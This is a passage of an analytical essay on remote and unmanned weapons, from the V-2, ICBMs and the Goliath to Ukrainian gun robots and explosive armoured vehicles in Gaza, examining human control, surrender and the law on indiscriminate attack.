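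The safeguards on the trigger evidently worked, since even the officials who had lost confidence in SWORDS reported no accidental shots. Uncommanded movement frightened people, because a loaded gun that swings towards its own side is dangerous even if it doesn't fire. Kongsberg's patent treats the circuits that move a weapon as safety-critical, along with those that fire it. Fahey feared that one bad accident could set armed robots back 10 or 20 years. No such accident happened, yet almost a decade later the US Army and Marine Corps still had no established programme for armed robots.

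### The Droid TW 12.7 at the crossroads

The Droid TW 12.7, a tracked Ukrainian robot that reportedly held a road junction for 45 days in 2025, had the mobile fighting role that SWORDS never got. Its maker, DevDroid, says it has a firing range of up to a kilometre and a top speed of 7 km/h. The turret holds 300 rounds for an M2 Browning, and the vehicle costs $26,000 to $29,000, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun*.

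The operator relied on drones to spot Russian movement and fired "once a threat was confirmed", a spokesperson for Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps told Washington Technology, without saying who confirmed it. In Business Insider's *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought off*, Mykola Zinkevych, who commands the strike company NC13, said that a command and observation post requested each mission. The operator was therefore apparently acting on other people's sightings and on a request from a post that was following the wider fight. The operator may have been able to check the target through the robot's own camera, but suppressive fire, which aims to keep an enemy from moving, often goes into a tree line where the gunner cannot see anyone.

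Batteries and ammunition limited the robot most. At 500 rounds a minute, 300 rounds last 36 seconds. Zinkevych said the robot left its post every two days for about four hours of maintenance by a crew 4 kilometres from the line of contact. The unit later bought spare batteries with its own money, which cut the maintenance to two hours.

Operator skill was another limit. The corps said that not every drone pilot could operate a ground robot, since the ground has far more obstacles than the air. Zinkevych told Liuksikov (2025), in *The Winner is Not the One Who Invented the Technology*, that training a machine-gunner is hard and training one to operate a software-heavy turret remotely is harder.

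Zinkevych told Business Insider that the robot served at several positions, but Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*, which draws on his interview with DevDroid, describes it going to one crossroads each day and withdrawing to cover each evening. "Held" may therefore mean that the robot kept returning to the position and the Russians did not take the position between its visits.

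The dates do not quite match either. The corps spokesperson placed the operation in the summer of 2025 and Business Insider in December, but Khomenko's *Ukraine’s Gun-Wielding Robot Holds Frontline Solo for Over a Month* describes reports of it that appeared on 15 November. December is probably when the corps released its video. NC13 dates only from August or September, though Zinkevych has counted the month-and-a-half operation among the successes that preceded the company's creation, which would fit a summer date.

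All of this comes from the unit and the maker, and both benefit from a success. DevDroid sells the robot, and NC13 raises money from the public to buy more. ArmyInform's *Our terminator* (2025) repeats the corps' statement that the Russians failed to break through and that no Ukrainians died. The corps has not revealed the location, and its video shows the gun firing at something out of frame. It is believable that a remotely operated gun fired from forward positions over several weeks, particularly as such missions have since become common. The number of attacks it stopped, and what would have happened without it, are much less certain.

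OECD's *Ukrainian AI Robot Gunner Repels Russian Forces on Eastern Front* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, wrongly describes an AI system as engaging the enemy directly. The unit has always described an operator at the controls. In dev.ua's *50% of our unit's fighters are former SZChshnyky*, an interview whose title refers to soldiers who had left their units without leave, Zinkevych called his company "partly autonomy haters". He accepts AI that helps to aim or to watch a sector, but does not want it to make decisions or even to drive.

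### Surrendering to a robot

A soldier facing a remote gun may want to surrender. The 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions prohibits attacking anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, as long as that person does not fight on or try to escape. The gun's operator therefore has to be able to recognise a surrender, stop firing and arrange for someone to take the prisoner.

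Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade claimed the first surrender to ground robots in July 2025. Vialko reports in *Ukrainian combat robots force Russian troops to surrender* that drones and explosive-carrying ground robots had struck Russian fortifications in the Kharkiv region, and that the soldiers surrendered as another robot approached. Zinkevych told Liuksikov that the robots had been sent to destroy the shelters before an infantry attack. They took prisoners instead, and infantry occupied the position within 15 minutes without firing.

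In January 2026 three Russian soldiers surrendered near Lyman to a lighter version of the Droid with a smaller machine gun. DevDroid's footage shows them approaching the robot one by one in white camouflage, according to SOFX's *Ukrainian Ground Robot Captures Three Russian Soldiers in Unmanned Assault* (2026). The Lowy Institute calls this probably the first recorded surrender to a remotely piloted ground vehicle, but the brigade had claimed one six months earlier. Ukraine's defence minister has said that more than 100 Russians surrendered that winter thanks to unmanned systems, which include flying drones.

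An operator needs a clear picture to recognise a surrender. Raised arms are easy to see in a narrow view at a kilometre, but the operator also wants to know whether the hands are empty, and the camera in the earlier example could not show that at three kilometres. Soldiers also have to know that they are under attack before they can surrender, and the law does not oblige an attacker to offer them the chance first. Noone describes five Russians near Dobropillya who never heard the two gun robots that, together with three drones, killed them.

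The operator then needs a way to answer. A loudspeaker would be the simplest, but a drone or robot can also guide the person surrendering. According to UNITED24 Media, drone operators have in several cases kept surrendering soldiers in view and directed them towards Ukrainian lines until troops could take custody. Everyone else who might shoot also has to know about the surrender. At the junction, for instance, the drone crews and the observation post would have needed to know at once, because even if the gunner held fire, another crew's drone could still attack the prisoner.

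A robot can carry a prisoner but cannot search one or treat a wound. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian soldiers evacuate Russian POW using ground robot* (2026) reports that a Droid TW 12.7 took a captured Russian from the front to other Ukrainian troops. The operator may not shoot prisoners even if nobody can reach them. The Protocol requires a force that cannot evacuate its prisoners to release them and take feasible precautions for their safety.

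As at a checkpoint, an operator in no personal danger can wait to see whether a surrender is sincere. If it is a trick, the operator loses a machine worth less than $30,000, whereas a hidden grenade might kill an infantryman.

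## The V-2 and the ICBM: weapons with no human control after launch

Once a V-2 rocket left the ground, its crew could not call off the attack, whereas the operator of a remote gun can cease fire when someone on the screen raises their hands. The V-2 was a German ballistic missile. Its engine ran for only the first part of the flight, and it travelled the rest of the way without power. It was 14 metres tall and carried about 900 kilograms of explosive as far as 320 kilometres. Germany first fired it in combat in September 1944, and its targets included London, Paris and Antwerp, according to DeVorkin and Neufeld (2011) of the Smithsonian Institution.

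Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) fly on the same principle as the V-2, and nobody can control either weapon after launch. The two differ in how much people have to decide beforehand.

### How the V-2 reached its target

The crew fired from a surveyed spot, so they knew the direction and distance to the target. They lined up one marked fin with the target and set the speed at which the engine would stop. The rocket rose straight up, and a timing mechanism then tilted it onto its course. Gyroscopes, spinning wheels that keep their direction when the rocket turns, sensed any drift. A simple analogue computer corrected the drift by moving rudders on the fins and graphite vanes in the exhaust.

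The V-2's engine ran for about a minute. On most V-2s, an instrument added up the acceleration to work out the speed, and shut the engine off when the rocket reached a set speed. Nothing steered the rocket after that. The whole flight lasted about five minutes.

The moment of cut-off largely determined where the rocket landed. If one ignores air resistance, the curve of the Earth and the height the rocket had already gained, the distance it fell through is

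$$R \approx \frac{v^2 \sin 2\theta}{g}$$

where *v* is the speed at cut-off, *θ* the angle of climb and *g* the acceleration of gravity. At 1,600 metres per second and 45 degrees this gives about 260 kilometres. A small error in the angle hardly matters at 45 degrees, but a 1 percent error in speed moves the impact by 2 percent of the distance, or about 5 kilometres. Even at the reduced thrust of its last moments, the engine added that much speed in little over a second. Pointing the rocket one degree off course would also have moved the impact by about 5 kilometres, to one side.

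About a fifth of V-2s followed a radio beam that kept them on heading, and on some V-2s a ground station measured the speed and sent the signal to stop the engine. This radio guidance worked only while the engine was running and gave the crew no view of the target. Stopping the engine early would not have cancelled the attack, because the rocket and its warhead would still have come down somewhere short of the city. Hitler reportedly welcomed the news in 1943 that the rocket would not need a beam, since the British could then not interfere with it.

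### Where the rockets fell

In 1936 the German army asked for a rocket with a scatter of only 2 or 3 miles (about 3 to 5 kilometres). In service, the V-2's typical miss was several kilometres at best and often more than ten. Only about half of the rockets that came down in England hit the London region.

A miss of that size rules out any target smaller than a city. Suppose that the impacts scatter evenly around the aiming point in a bell-curve pattern, and that half of them fall within a distance *m*. The chance that one rocket lands within a distance *r* of the aiming point is then

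$$P = 1 - 2^{-(r/m)^2}$$

With a generous *m* of 6 kilometres, about one rocket in 1,300 would land within 200 metres of a chosen factory or headquarters. The crews would have needed to fire about 900 rockets for an even chance of at least one such hit.

German crews once tried to hit a small target with the V-2, firing eleven in March 1945 at the bridge at Remagen, which American troops had captured and were using to cross the Rhine. None hit the bridge, and at least one came down near Cologne.

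Germany fired more than 3,000 V-2s. The Australian War Memorial's *V2 rocket* says that 1,600 of them were aimed at Antwerp, a port through which the Allies brought in supplies. According to the Bunkermuseum Antwerpen, 927 had been aimed at the city by the end of 1944, more than twice as many as at London. The deadliest rocket hit the Rex, a full cinema, on 16 December 1944 and killed 567 people, more than half of them Allied servicemen. The crew that fired it could not have known that servicemen were there, or even that there was a cinema.

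By one widely used estimate, V-2s killed 9,000 soldiers and civilians at their targets. Parks (1990), in *Air War and the Law of War*, reproduces a count of 60,595 civilians killed by all forms of bombardment in Great Britain, including 2,754 killed by rockets and 51,509 by ordinary bombing.

More people seem to have died building the rocket than in its attacks. The Nazi regime sent thousands of prisoners to the Mittelbau-Dora concentration camp to build the factory and assemble the missiles, and at least 10,000 died of illness, beatings or starvation, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Wernher von Braun's V-2 Rocket*. The Australian War Memorial puts the deaths at about 26,000 of some 60,000 forced workers in the whole programme. The prisoners also dug tunnels and built other weapons, so any total depends on which deaths one attributes to the V-2.

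### The four questions asked of the V-2

V-2 launch crews were up to 320 kilometres from the people they were attacking and saw the target only as a position on a map. After a launch, the Germans could hardly tell where the rocket had landed, and they relied partly on agents in Britain. British intelligence controlled those agents and had them send false reports, which led the Germans to aim short, so more rockets fell east of central London.

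The launch was the last human decision in a V-2 attack, because nobody could call off the rocket in flight. Commanders had already chosen a city as the target, and the firing crew could not pick a more exact one because the rocket was too inaccurate to hit it. The people below could not take shelter because the rocket travelled faster than sound and they could not hear it coming.

Crewed bombers of the time were not necessarily more accurate. A wartime British study of night raids found that two-thirds of crews missed their targets by more than 5 miles, according to the US Air Force's *International Law The Conduct of Armed Conflict and Air Operations* (1976). A bomber crew could turn back, or hold their bombs if they could not find the target, but their accuracy depended on navigation and bombsights, and having men aboard did not make up for poor ones.

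### Indiscriminate attack

Modern law has a name for attacks like these. Article 51 of the 1977 Additional Protocol prohibits indiscriminate attacks, meaning those that are likely to strike soldiers and civilians without distinction. It describes three kinds:

1. The attacker does not direct the attack at a specific military objective. A gunner who fires an accurate gun at random into a town does this.
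2. The attacker uses a weapon or method that nobody can direct at a specific military objective.
3. The attacker uses a weapon or method whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. Biological weapons are the usual example, because a disease spreads beyond the attacker's control.

The article adds two examples. One is treating several clearly separate military targets in a town as a single target and bombing the whole area. The other is any attack that breaks the rule of proportionality.

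States adopted the definition by 77 votes to one, with 16 abstentions. France voted against it, fearing that such a complex rule would hamper a country defending itself from invasion, but later ratified the Protocol without a reservation on this point. *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross, concludes that the definition is now customary law, so it also binds states that never joined the Protocol, such as the United States.

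The V-2 fits the second kind. The port of Antwerp was a military objective, and shelling it with an accurate gun could have been lawful, but nobody could direct a V-2 at a port. The Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the Protocol uses the V-2 as its example of a long-range missile that cannot be aimed exactly at its objective. The commentary does not bind courts, but lawyers and judges rely on it heavily. Laurent Gisel, a Red Cross legal adviser writing in his own name, cites the V-2 passage in the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *Conduct of Hostilities* (2015) and calls the V-1 and V-2 attacks the "paradigmatic example" of an indiscriminate attack. (The V-1 was a small pilotless aircraft that flew a set distance and then dived.)

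The V-2 falls far short of the accuracy that courts now expect, as later cases show. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader, over a rocket attack on Zagreb in 1995. The trial judges found that the rockets scattered by about a kilometre and could not hit specific targets there. On appeal, Martić argued that the scatter was only 180 by 165 metres, and the appeal judges replied that even this would hardly make the trial judges' finding unreasonable. The tribunal never set a general limit. In another case, trial judges treated shells that landed more than 200 metres from a military objective as evidence of an indiscriminate attack, but the appeal judges rejected that standard without offering a new one.

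Gisel stresses that the surroundings matter. A weapon too inaccurate for a city may be lawful on an open battlefield, so the V-2, which Germany used against cities, might not have been indiscriminate if fired at an army spread across an empty desert.

None of these rules was in a treaty in 1944. A 1923 draft code of air warfare would have forbidden the indiscriminate bombardment of civilians, but states never adopted it. The US Air Force notes that the prosecutors at Nuremberg did not charge any of the major war criminals with indiscriminate bombing, so the judgment set no limits on air warfare. Telford Taylor, who led the prosecution at the later Nuremberg trials, explained that both sides had destroyed cities from the air, the Allies more successfully. The 1947 Mittelbau-Dora trial dealt with the treatment of the camp's prisoners, not with the people the rockets hit.

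The prosecutors' silence does not imply approval. In 1948 an international Red Cross conference asked governments to ban "non-directed weapons" that cannot be aimed precisely. The ICRC's *Atomic weapons and non-directed missiles* (1950) repeated the appeal and mentioned the "rocket bombs" of the war as a step towards a new kind of warfare that made it impossible to spare civilians. In 1976 the US Air Force wrote that the V-1 and the incendiary balloons Japan released to drift across the Pacific had been regarded as unlawful, but it did not mention the V-2.

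The Red Cross uses the V-2 as an example of an indiscriminate weapon, which makes it a poor precedent for anyone arguing that the world has accepted unmanned weapons. The V-2 also gives little support to critics of remote weapons, because the operator of a remote gun can aim at one person. Using the rocket against cities was unlawful because nobody could aim it at anything smaller, and a bomb dropped from a crewed aircraft with as little accuracy would have the same fault.

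### Who can launch an ICBM

An ICBM is far more accurate than a V-2. The Minuteman III, which the United States keeps in about 400 underground silos, can reach Russia in about half an hour and usually lands within a few hundred metres of its aiming point. Like the V-2, it steers mainly while its engines are burning, using gyroscopes and accelerometers, and the warhead then falls unpowered. The warhead explodes with the force of about 300,000 tonnes of TNT, so the people who control these missiles have worried much more about who can fire them.

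The American procedure puts a series of human actions between the decision and the launch:

| Step | Who acts, and how | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The president decides, after consulting advisers if there is time | A nuclear war that someone else starts |
| Proof of identity | An officer in a military command centre issues a challenge, and the president answers with a code from a card | An impostor |
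| Message | The command centre sends a short coded order with the war plan to carry out, the time to fire and the codes that unlock the missiles | Crews who want to fire without an order |
| Check of the message | Two officers in an underground launch centre compare it with codes from a locked safe | A forged order |
| Launch command | Both officers turn their switches together, too far apart for one person to do it alone | One rogue officer |
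| Agreement | A second launch centre normally has to send the same command | A rogue crew |

Five launch centres share control of 50 missiles. A crew that sees another centre trying to launch without a valid order can send a signal to block the launch.

Each step helps prevent a launch the president did not order, but none of them checks whether the order is right. US law does not require anyone else to agree to a launch. General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, said in 2017 that he would tell a president if an order was illegal and would look for lawful options. Officers who receive an unlawful order could stop it this way if they have the time and courage to object.

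The crews in the launch centres have less room to object. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to be a launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him. It saw the question as dangerous because deterrence depends on crews who carry out a valid order within minutes. Crews confirm that the order is genuine but do not judge the target, which they may not know.

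Planners make most targeting judgements long in advance, when they write them into the war plans. The Nautilus Institute's *US Strategic Command on Nuclear Weapons Laws of Armed Conflict* describes ten documents in which the command holds that nuclear weapons are not inherently illegal but that the law of war tightly limits how the United States may plan for and use them. Jacobs (2021) notes that public calls to keep the deterrent credible barely mention the law, and proposes that any new appraisal of American policy should begin with it.

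A plan can be years old when a president invokes it. Even if the planners correctly estimated how many civilians lived near an airfield, a refugee camp may have grown up beside it since. A president with a few minutes to choose between ready-made options is unlikely to learn about the camp.

### Why nobody can call an ICBM back

No one can recall a Minuteman after launch, and operational missiles carry no device for destroying them in flight. The Air Force fits one to the Minutemen it test-launches from California so that safety officers can blow up a missile that strays off course.

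The main reason ICBMs cannot be stopped after launch is that an enemy may try to send any signal that can stop them. An opponent who stole or guessed the codes could destroy the whole attack in the air, and an opponent believed to have them would no longer be deterred. A jammed ground robot poses the same problem on a much smaller scale. A self-destruct device could also go off by accident and make the missile less reliable.

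The physicist Sherman Frankel argued in 1990 that these objections were not decisive. He proposed coded devices that would let a country destroy its own missiles after an unauthorised or accidental launch. If each missile had its own long code, an enemy who learned one could stop only one missile. The armed forces already trusted codes to keep the weapons locked in peacetime. But a missile that fails to unlock can be repaired, whereas a country would learn that a destruct code had been stolen only in the middle of a war. Leaders who thought they could undo a launch might also order one on weaker evidence. The United States has not adopted the idea.

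The inability to recall a missile matters most when a warning is false. On 3 June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused American warning displays to show Soviet missiles on their way, first a few and then thousands. Bomber crews started their engines, then shut them down when officers realised the mistake. If the bombers had taken off, they could still have turned back, because the crews needed a further order to attack. If the president had launched the missiles, no one could have recalled them, even if the faulty chip had been discovered ten minutes later.

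William Perry, US defence secretary from 1994 to 1997, argued in 2016 that land-based missiles should be scrapped, partly because they cannot be recalled after launch. The enemy knows where the silos are, so a president who receives a warning has less than 30 minutes to decide whether to fire the missiles before they are destroyed. Supporters of the missiles reply that no president is obliged to fire on warning, since submarines would survive an attack and could retaliate later. They add that an enemy would need hundreds of warheads to destroy the silos, which makes a surprise attack less attractive. Both sides accept that a launch is irrevocable. This is also true of missiles fired from submarines, but submarines are hard to find, so their crews are under less pressure to fire quickly.

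Launching an ICBM requires far more human authorisation than launching a V-2 did, but people have no more control over the missile after launch. Once their commanders had picked a city, German crews routinely fired V-2s several times a day. An American ICBM launch would need the president and at least four officers in two separate places. The lack of control after launch is worse for the ICBM in one respect, because its half-hour flight is long enough for people to discover a mistake they can no longer correct.

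### Accepting a weapon on condition that it is not used

Most defenders of the ICBM defend keeping it as a deterrent, to prevent an attack by threatening to retaliate, rather than firing it. On this view, a missile that is never fired has done its job. Bernard Brodie, one of the first theorists of nuclear strategy, wrote in 1946 that the chief purpose of the American armed forces had until then been to win wars, and from then on would have to be to avert them.

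The threat of retaliation works only if the enemy believes it, and the surest way to make the enemy believe it is to mean it. The crews therefore have to be ready to kill large numbers of civilians, but many people think it is wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka argued that a leader may be right to form the intention to retaliate if forming it is the only way to prevent a great harm, although carrying it out would be wrong. The intention has good effects of its own because it may prevent the attack that would call for retaliation.

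In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer argued that the threat behind nuclear deterrence was itself immoral. He thought states could excuse it only as a response to a permanent emergency, and that they were obliged to look for an alternative. The American Catholic bishops accepted deterrence in 1983 on strict conditions, including that it be a step towards disarmament. Pope Francis withdrew even that conditional support, and said at Hiroshima in 2019 that both using and possessing nuclear weapons were immoral.

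Lawyers are similarly divided. A committee of the New York County Lawyers' Association argues that using or threatening to use nuclear weapons is unlawful under rules that the United States itself recognises. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, advised in 1996 that both would generally violate the law of war, but could not decide whether this held when a state's survival was at stake. The objection to the V-2 does not apply to an accurate warhead, which can be aimed at a missile silo or a naval base. The objection to the warhead's effects is harder to answer, because fallout drifts with the wind and a warhead that destroys a base on the edge of a city will also harm the city.

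Even if the defenders are right that a threat can be acceptable when carrying it out would not be, their case depends on how likely it is that the missiles will never be launched, and nobody knows that figure. If the risk of nuclear war were a constant 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one war in 80 years would be about 55 percent. At 0.1 percent a year, it would be about 8 percent. Defenders can point out that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that record is compatible with either figure. They also have to weigh the risk of nuclear war against the risk of the large conventional wars that deterrence may have prevented, which is no easier to measure.

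## The Goliath and other weapons steered by wire or radio

When Germany was firing V-2s, its soldiers also had the Goliath, a miniature tracked vehicle packed with explosive. An operator drove it by wire up to a tank, bunker or building and detonated it there. The operator could stop it at any time before it exploded, whereas nobody could call back a V-2 after launch.

Inventors had been steering weapons by wire since the nineteenth century. In 1867 John Lewis Lay, a former US naval officer, began work on a torpedo that an operator on shore could steer with electric signals, according to Mechanix Illustrated's *A Brief Early History of Unmanned Systems* (2017). He later filled orders from the United States, Egypt, Peru and Russia. The French tried explosive vehicles with trailing cables during the First World War, but tanks soon looked more promising. In 1940 the Germans recovered a newer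 French prototype from the Seine, where the French had dumped it, and the Borgward company developed the Goliath from it, according to HistoryNet.

### Driving a Goliath

A Goliath was about 1.6 metres long and 60 centimetres high. The first model had electric motors, carried 60 kilograms of explosive and trailed a cable up to 650 metres long, according to *Goliath, Sd.Kfz. 302*, a description by the Dutch war museum Oorlogsmuseum. A later petrol model carried about 100 kilograms. American wartime estimates of the charge range from 80 to 200 pounds (36 to 91 kilograms), perhaps because the Americans had examined different models.

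The petrol model had an electromagnetic clutch for each track. To turn left, the operator cut the current to the left clutch so only the right track kept driving, according to Lone Sentry's *Goliath*, which draws on a US catalogue of April 1945. The operator detonated the charge by throwing a switch on the control box, which sent current from a battery down the same cable.

At 10 km/h, the top speed given by the museum, a Goliath took about four minutes to cover 650 metres. The operator could stop it anywhere on the way, or let it reach the target without detonating it. The operator therefore made the last decision at the moment of detonation, as the operator of a remote gun does at the moment of firing.

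The Goliath had no camera, so its operator needed a direct view of both the vehicle and the target, which Intelligence Bulletin's *Remote-Controlled Demolition Vehicles* (1944), written for Allied soldiers, lists as a drawback. That view could show little, judging by Johnson's criteria. A good naked eye resolves about 30 line pairs per degree, so a person half a metre wide and 650 metres away spans about 1.3 line pairs, slightly too few for an even chance of detection. Binoculars with sixfold magnification, if held still, would raise the figure to nearly 8, ample for recognising a person, but would not show who was inside a building.

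Cutting the Goliath's cable stopped the attack, because the cable carried both the steering signals and the firing current. A Goliath with a broken cable was therefore useless to its operators and fairly safe for bystanders.

### Why the Goliath disappointed

Borgward built 7,579 Goliaths according to HistoryNet, or 7,564 according to Military History Matters, but few achieved much. The U.S. War Department's *Handbook on German Military Forces* (1945) calls German remote-controlled demolition vehicles "unsuccessful in action" and adds that small-arms fire usually stopped them. The Goliath had thin armour and only 11.4 centimetres of ground clearance, so it got stuck on rubble. Five or six men had to prepare each one, which drew enemy fire. Each electric Goliath cost about 3,000 Reichsmarks and blew up on its first successful mission. According to the Dutch museum, production of this model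 ended in January 1944 because it was expensive and had little effect.

The Goliath did the most damage in Warsaw, where the Polish Home Army rose against the German occupation on 1 August 1944. The Germans lost some 270 tanks in the city's narrow, blocked streets and turned to remote-controlled vehicles. According to Polish sources cited by HistoryNet, the Germans used some 92 Goliaths in at least 56 attacks, and the Goliaths and a larger vehicle, the B-IV, damaged or destroyed several landmarks, including St John's Cathedral, a bank and a school.

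The Poles put low barriers of scrap and paving stones in front of key positions and named them "Little Davids". Some fighters crawled through the ruins with axes and wirecutters to sever the cables. Polish and German sources suggest that German crews sometimes responded by marching civilians in front of the vehicles as human shields. In those cases, a person controlled the weapon and could see the civilians.

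### What other wartime operators saw

Operators controlled several other weapons of the period by radio, and most also relied on their own eyesight.

| Weapon | Where the operator was | What the operator saw | Last human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet radio-controlled tanks, used against Finland in 1939–40 | In a second tank, up to about 1.5 km behind | The ground ahead, through the second tank's own sights | Firing the flamethrower or machine gun |
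| German B-IV demolition vehicle, from 1942 | In a tank or assault gun | The vehicle and the target, through the tank's sights | Detonating the charge after the vehicle had dropped it and backed away |
| German Hs 293 and Fritz X anti-ship bombs, from 1943 | In the bomber that released them | The ship, and a flare on the bomb's tail | The last steering correction before impact |
| American TDR-1 assault drone, 1944 | In an aircraft accompanying it | A television picture from the drone's nose | The final dive, or the release of its bombs |

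The B-IV was large enough for a soldier to drive it most of the way to its target, then climb out so that it could be steered the rest of the way by radio. Unlike the Goliath, it could survive an attack. Borgward built 1,181 of them and fitted at least one with an experimental television camera.

The Hs 293 was a small glider with a rocket motor, and the Fritz X was a heavy bomb with movable fins. The operator used a joystick to keep the weapon's flare lined up with the ship. An American description of one of these glide bombs, reproduced by Lone Sentry, mentions five flare candles that burned one after another so that the operator always had a light to follow.

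Ships suited this method because they are big and stand out against the sea. On 9 September 1943, a day after Italy's surrender became public, German aircraft sank the Italian battleship *Roma* with Fritz X bombs. Four days later, off Salerno, a German glide bomb hit the British hospital ship *Newfoundland*, which was brightly lit and carried Red Cross markings. Someone in the bomber's crew had steered the bomb into a legally protected ship, either because the crew ignored the markings or because they failed to make them out.

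### The first weapon to send back a picture

The US Navy's assault drones were the first weapons that an operator steered using a picture sent from the weapon. Commander Delmar Fahrney began the research in 1936 with target drones for anti-aircraft gunners, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command. The electronics company RCA then supplied a television camera small enough to fly. In an April 1942 trial, a Navy officer in an aircraft about 20 miles away used the picture from a drone to launch a torpedo at an American destroyer.

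It is less clear who first did this in combat. Air & Space's *The First Drone Strike* credits the TDR-1, which attacked Japanese guns on a beached ship off Bougainville on 27 September 1944. But American forces also had a television-equipped glide bomb in Europe, according to a history kept by Monash University. They appear to have dropped the first ones over France in August 1944.

The Navy's Project Anvil also preceded the TDR-1's attacks. *A Brief History of Early Unmanned Aircraft* (Keane and Carr, 2013) describes it as very similar to an Army effort, but using the Navy's version of the B-24 bomber. A crew took off in a bomber full of explosives and parachuted out, and an operator in another aircraft took over by radio and television. In early September 1944, one operator aimed for the submarine pens on Heligoland but mistakenly flew the bomber into the neighbouring island. The TDR-1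 can therefore be called the first purpose-built drone aircraft to attack this way, but it was probably not the first television-guided weapon.

The TDR-1's operator watched a green, high-contrast picture on a five-inch screen, clear enough to show a ship on the horizon. Four drones set out on the first combat mission, each carrying a 2,000-pound bomb. One disappeared at sea, another crashed 30 yards from the guns without exploding, the third probably hit the ship, and the fourth hit it squarely.

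Of the 46 drones that the unit sent out over the following month, 15 never reached their objective, and perhaps half of the rest, or about a third of the total, hit or came close enough to do damage. According to Pacific Wrecks, interference with the radio control caused the loss of two on a single mission in October. The Navy concluded that the drone could attack precisely if the target was large and distinct enough "to be visible in the television screen". The screen could show a gun on a stranded ship but would not have shown a particular person in a street clearly enough. The Navy withdrew the drones before anyone could improve the picture.

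### Explosive robots in Ukraine

Ukrainian units now use ground robots for much the same job as the Goliath. The Lowy Institute reports that in January 2026 the 3rd Assault Brigade released footage of a robot carrying 12 TM-62 anti-tank mines to attack Russian soldiers sheltering in a building. Each mine holds roughly 7.5 kilograms of explosive, so the robot carried about 90 kilograms, close to the load of the petrol Goliath.

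Today's operator can steer through a camera and a radio or satellite link, and so doesn't have to watch the vehicle from a nearby trench. But one Ukrainian officer said that in some conditions ground robots still fail to reach their destination four times out of five, because of Russian drones and rough terrain. At that rate, if the failures are independent, a unit has to send three robots for a roughly even chance that at least one arrives.

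Soldiers who shelter in a building make it a military objective, so an attack like this can be lawful. The operator still has to establish that soldiers are inside and consider whether civilians are there too. The robot's camera may show who is inside only once the robot is through the door, if at all, and by then the crew has probably decided who is there from drone footage or other reports.

### Explosive armoured vehicles in Gaza

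Israel has used a much larger vehicle, the M113, in the same way. It bought these American armoured personnel carriers in the 1970s and later put them into storage because they protected soldiers poorly. *Israeli vehicles wrecked in Gaza may have been remote-controlled bombs* (Tollast, 2024) includes a picture of an unmanned M113 in Israeli tests in 2013. A Palestinian researcher quoted by The National (2025) said the first recorded use in Gaza was in Jabalia in May 2024, and described soldiers driving the vehicles remotely in among buildings and detonating them before the infantry advanced.

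Reuters (2026) investigated their use in Gaza City in the six weeks before the ceasefire of 10 October 2025. Three military experts estimated that each vehicle carried 1 to 3 tonnes of explosive, as much as 17 to 50 electric Goliaths carried. Such a blast could bring down a multi-storey building and throw fragments hundreds of metres. Gaza's Civil Defence said the army detonated hundreds of these vehicles, up to 20 a day. The Israeli military did not answer a question about the number.

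Israel says the vehicles save soldiers' lives by setting off booby traps. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said in August 2025 that Hamas had placed explosives in "just about every single building" in the evacuated areas. The army estimated that the method had neutralised thousands of explosive charges, according to JNS's *IDF deploys robotic APCs ahead of Gaza City offensive*. A newer version can set down its charge and withdraw before the explosion, as the B-IV did. The military told Reuters that it reviews targets before an attack and chooses munitions to minimise harm to civilians.

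Hamas denied booby-trapping buildings and said it could not have done so on that scale. Outsiders will find it hard to determine who is right, because an explosion that sets off a trap also destroys most of the evidence of the trap.

Critics object to both the size of the explosions and the choice of buildings. Two legal scholars, the UN human rights office and two of the military experts told Reuters that using such charges in dense residential areas may have broken the law of war. Ajith Sunghay, who heads the UN office for the Palestinian territories, said that possible booby traps in some buildings could not justify mass destruction. He added that the demolitions could amount to wanton destruction of property, a war crime, if they were not militarily necessary.

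A statement republished in AURDIP's *Around 300 Gaza residential units destroyed each day* goes further and calls the vehicles inherently indiscriminate. That description fits the V-2 better, because an operator can steer an M113 to a particular house. The stronger objections are that a charge of several tonnes may do excessive damage to surrounding houses, and that each building needs its own military justification.

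Hesham Badawi told Reuters that an explosive vehicle destroyed his five-storey home in the Tel al-Hawa district on 14 September 2025, that he had received no warning, and that his relatives escaped "by a miracle". Residents, Israeli security sources and Gazan authorities agreed that people had left after Israeli warnings in most cases, but not all. Reuters could not establish what the target was at Badawi's house, and the military did not respond to questions about it. Reuters also could not determine which weapons were used on most of the roughly 650 buildings destroyed in the area during those weeks.

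An Israeli security source told Reuters that the army used more of these vehicles partly because the United States had restricted deliveries of heavy bombs and armoured bulldozers. In excerpts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, soldiers told an Israeli journalist that the vehicles were a cheaper way to destroy buildings that the air force would once have bombed. If these accounts are right, the army had often decided to destroy a building before it chose which weapon to use.

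Operators can still lose control of the vehicle. Israel National News' *Israeli robot APC goes rogue, IDF airstrikes nearly spark diplomatic crisis* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a runaway Israeli robotic carrier prompted air strikes that mistakenly targeted a Lebanese Army vehicle. No injuries were reported.

When the link works, the operator of an M113 packed with explosives can cancel the detonation until the last second, as a Goliath's operator could in 1942. This can save a family in the target building only if the operator knows they are there and is willing and permitted to stop.

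## Cruise missiles and homing weapons: guidance without an operator

An operator has to steer an M113 packed with explosives all the way to its target, but cruise missiles and homing weapons steer themselves after launch. A cruise missile is a winged, powered, pilotless aircraft that carries a warhead to its target. A homing weapon follows something that the target gives off or reflects, such as heat, noise or a radar echo. People choose what each of these weapons attacks, but the choice ranges from a single vehicle to a stretch of sea, depending on the weapon.

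The table starts with the weapons that leave least to the machine.

| Weapon | What people choose | What the machine does | Last human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
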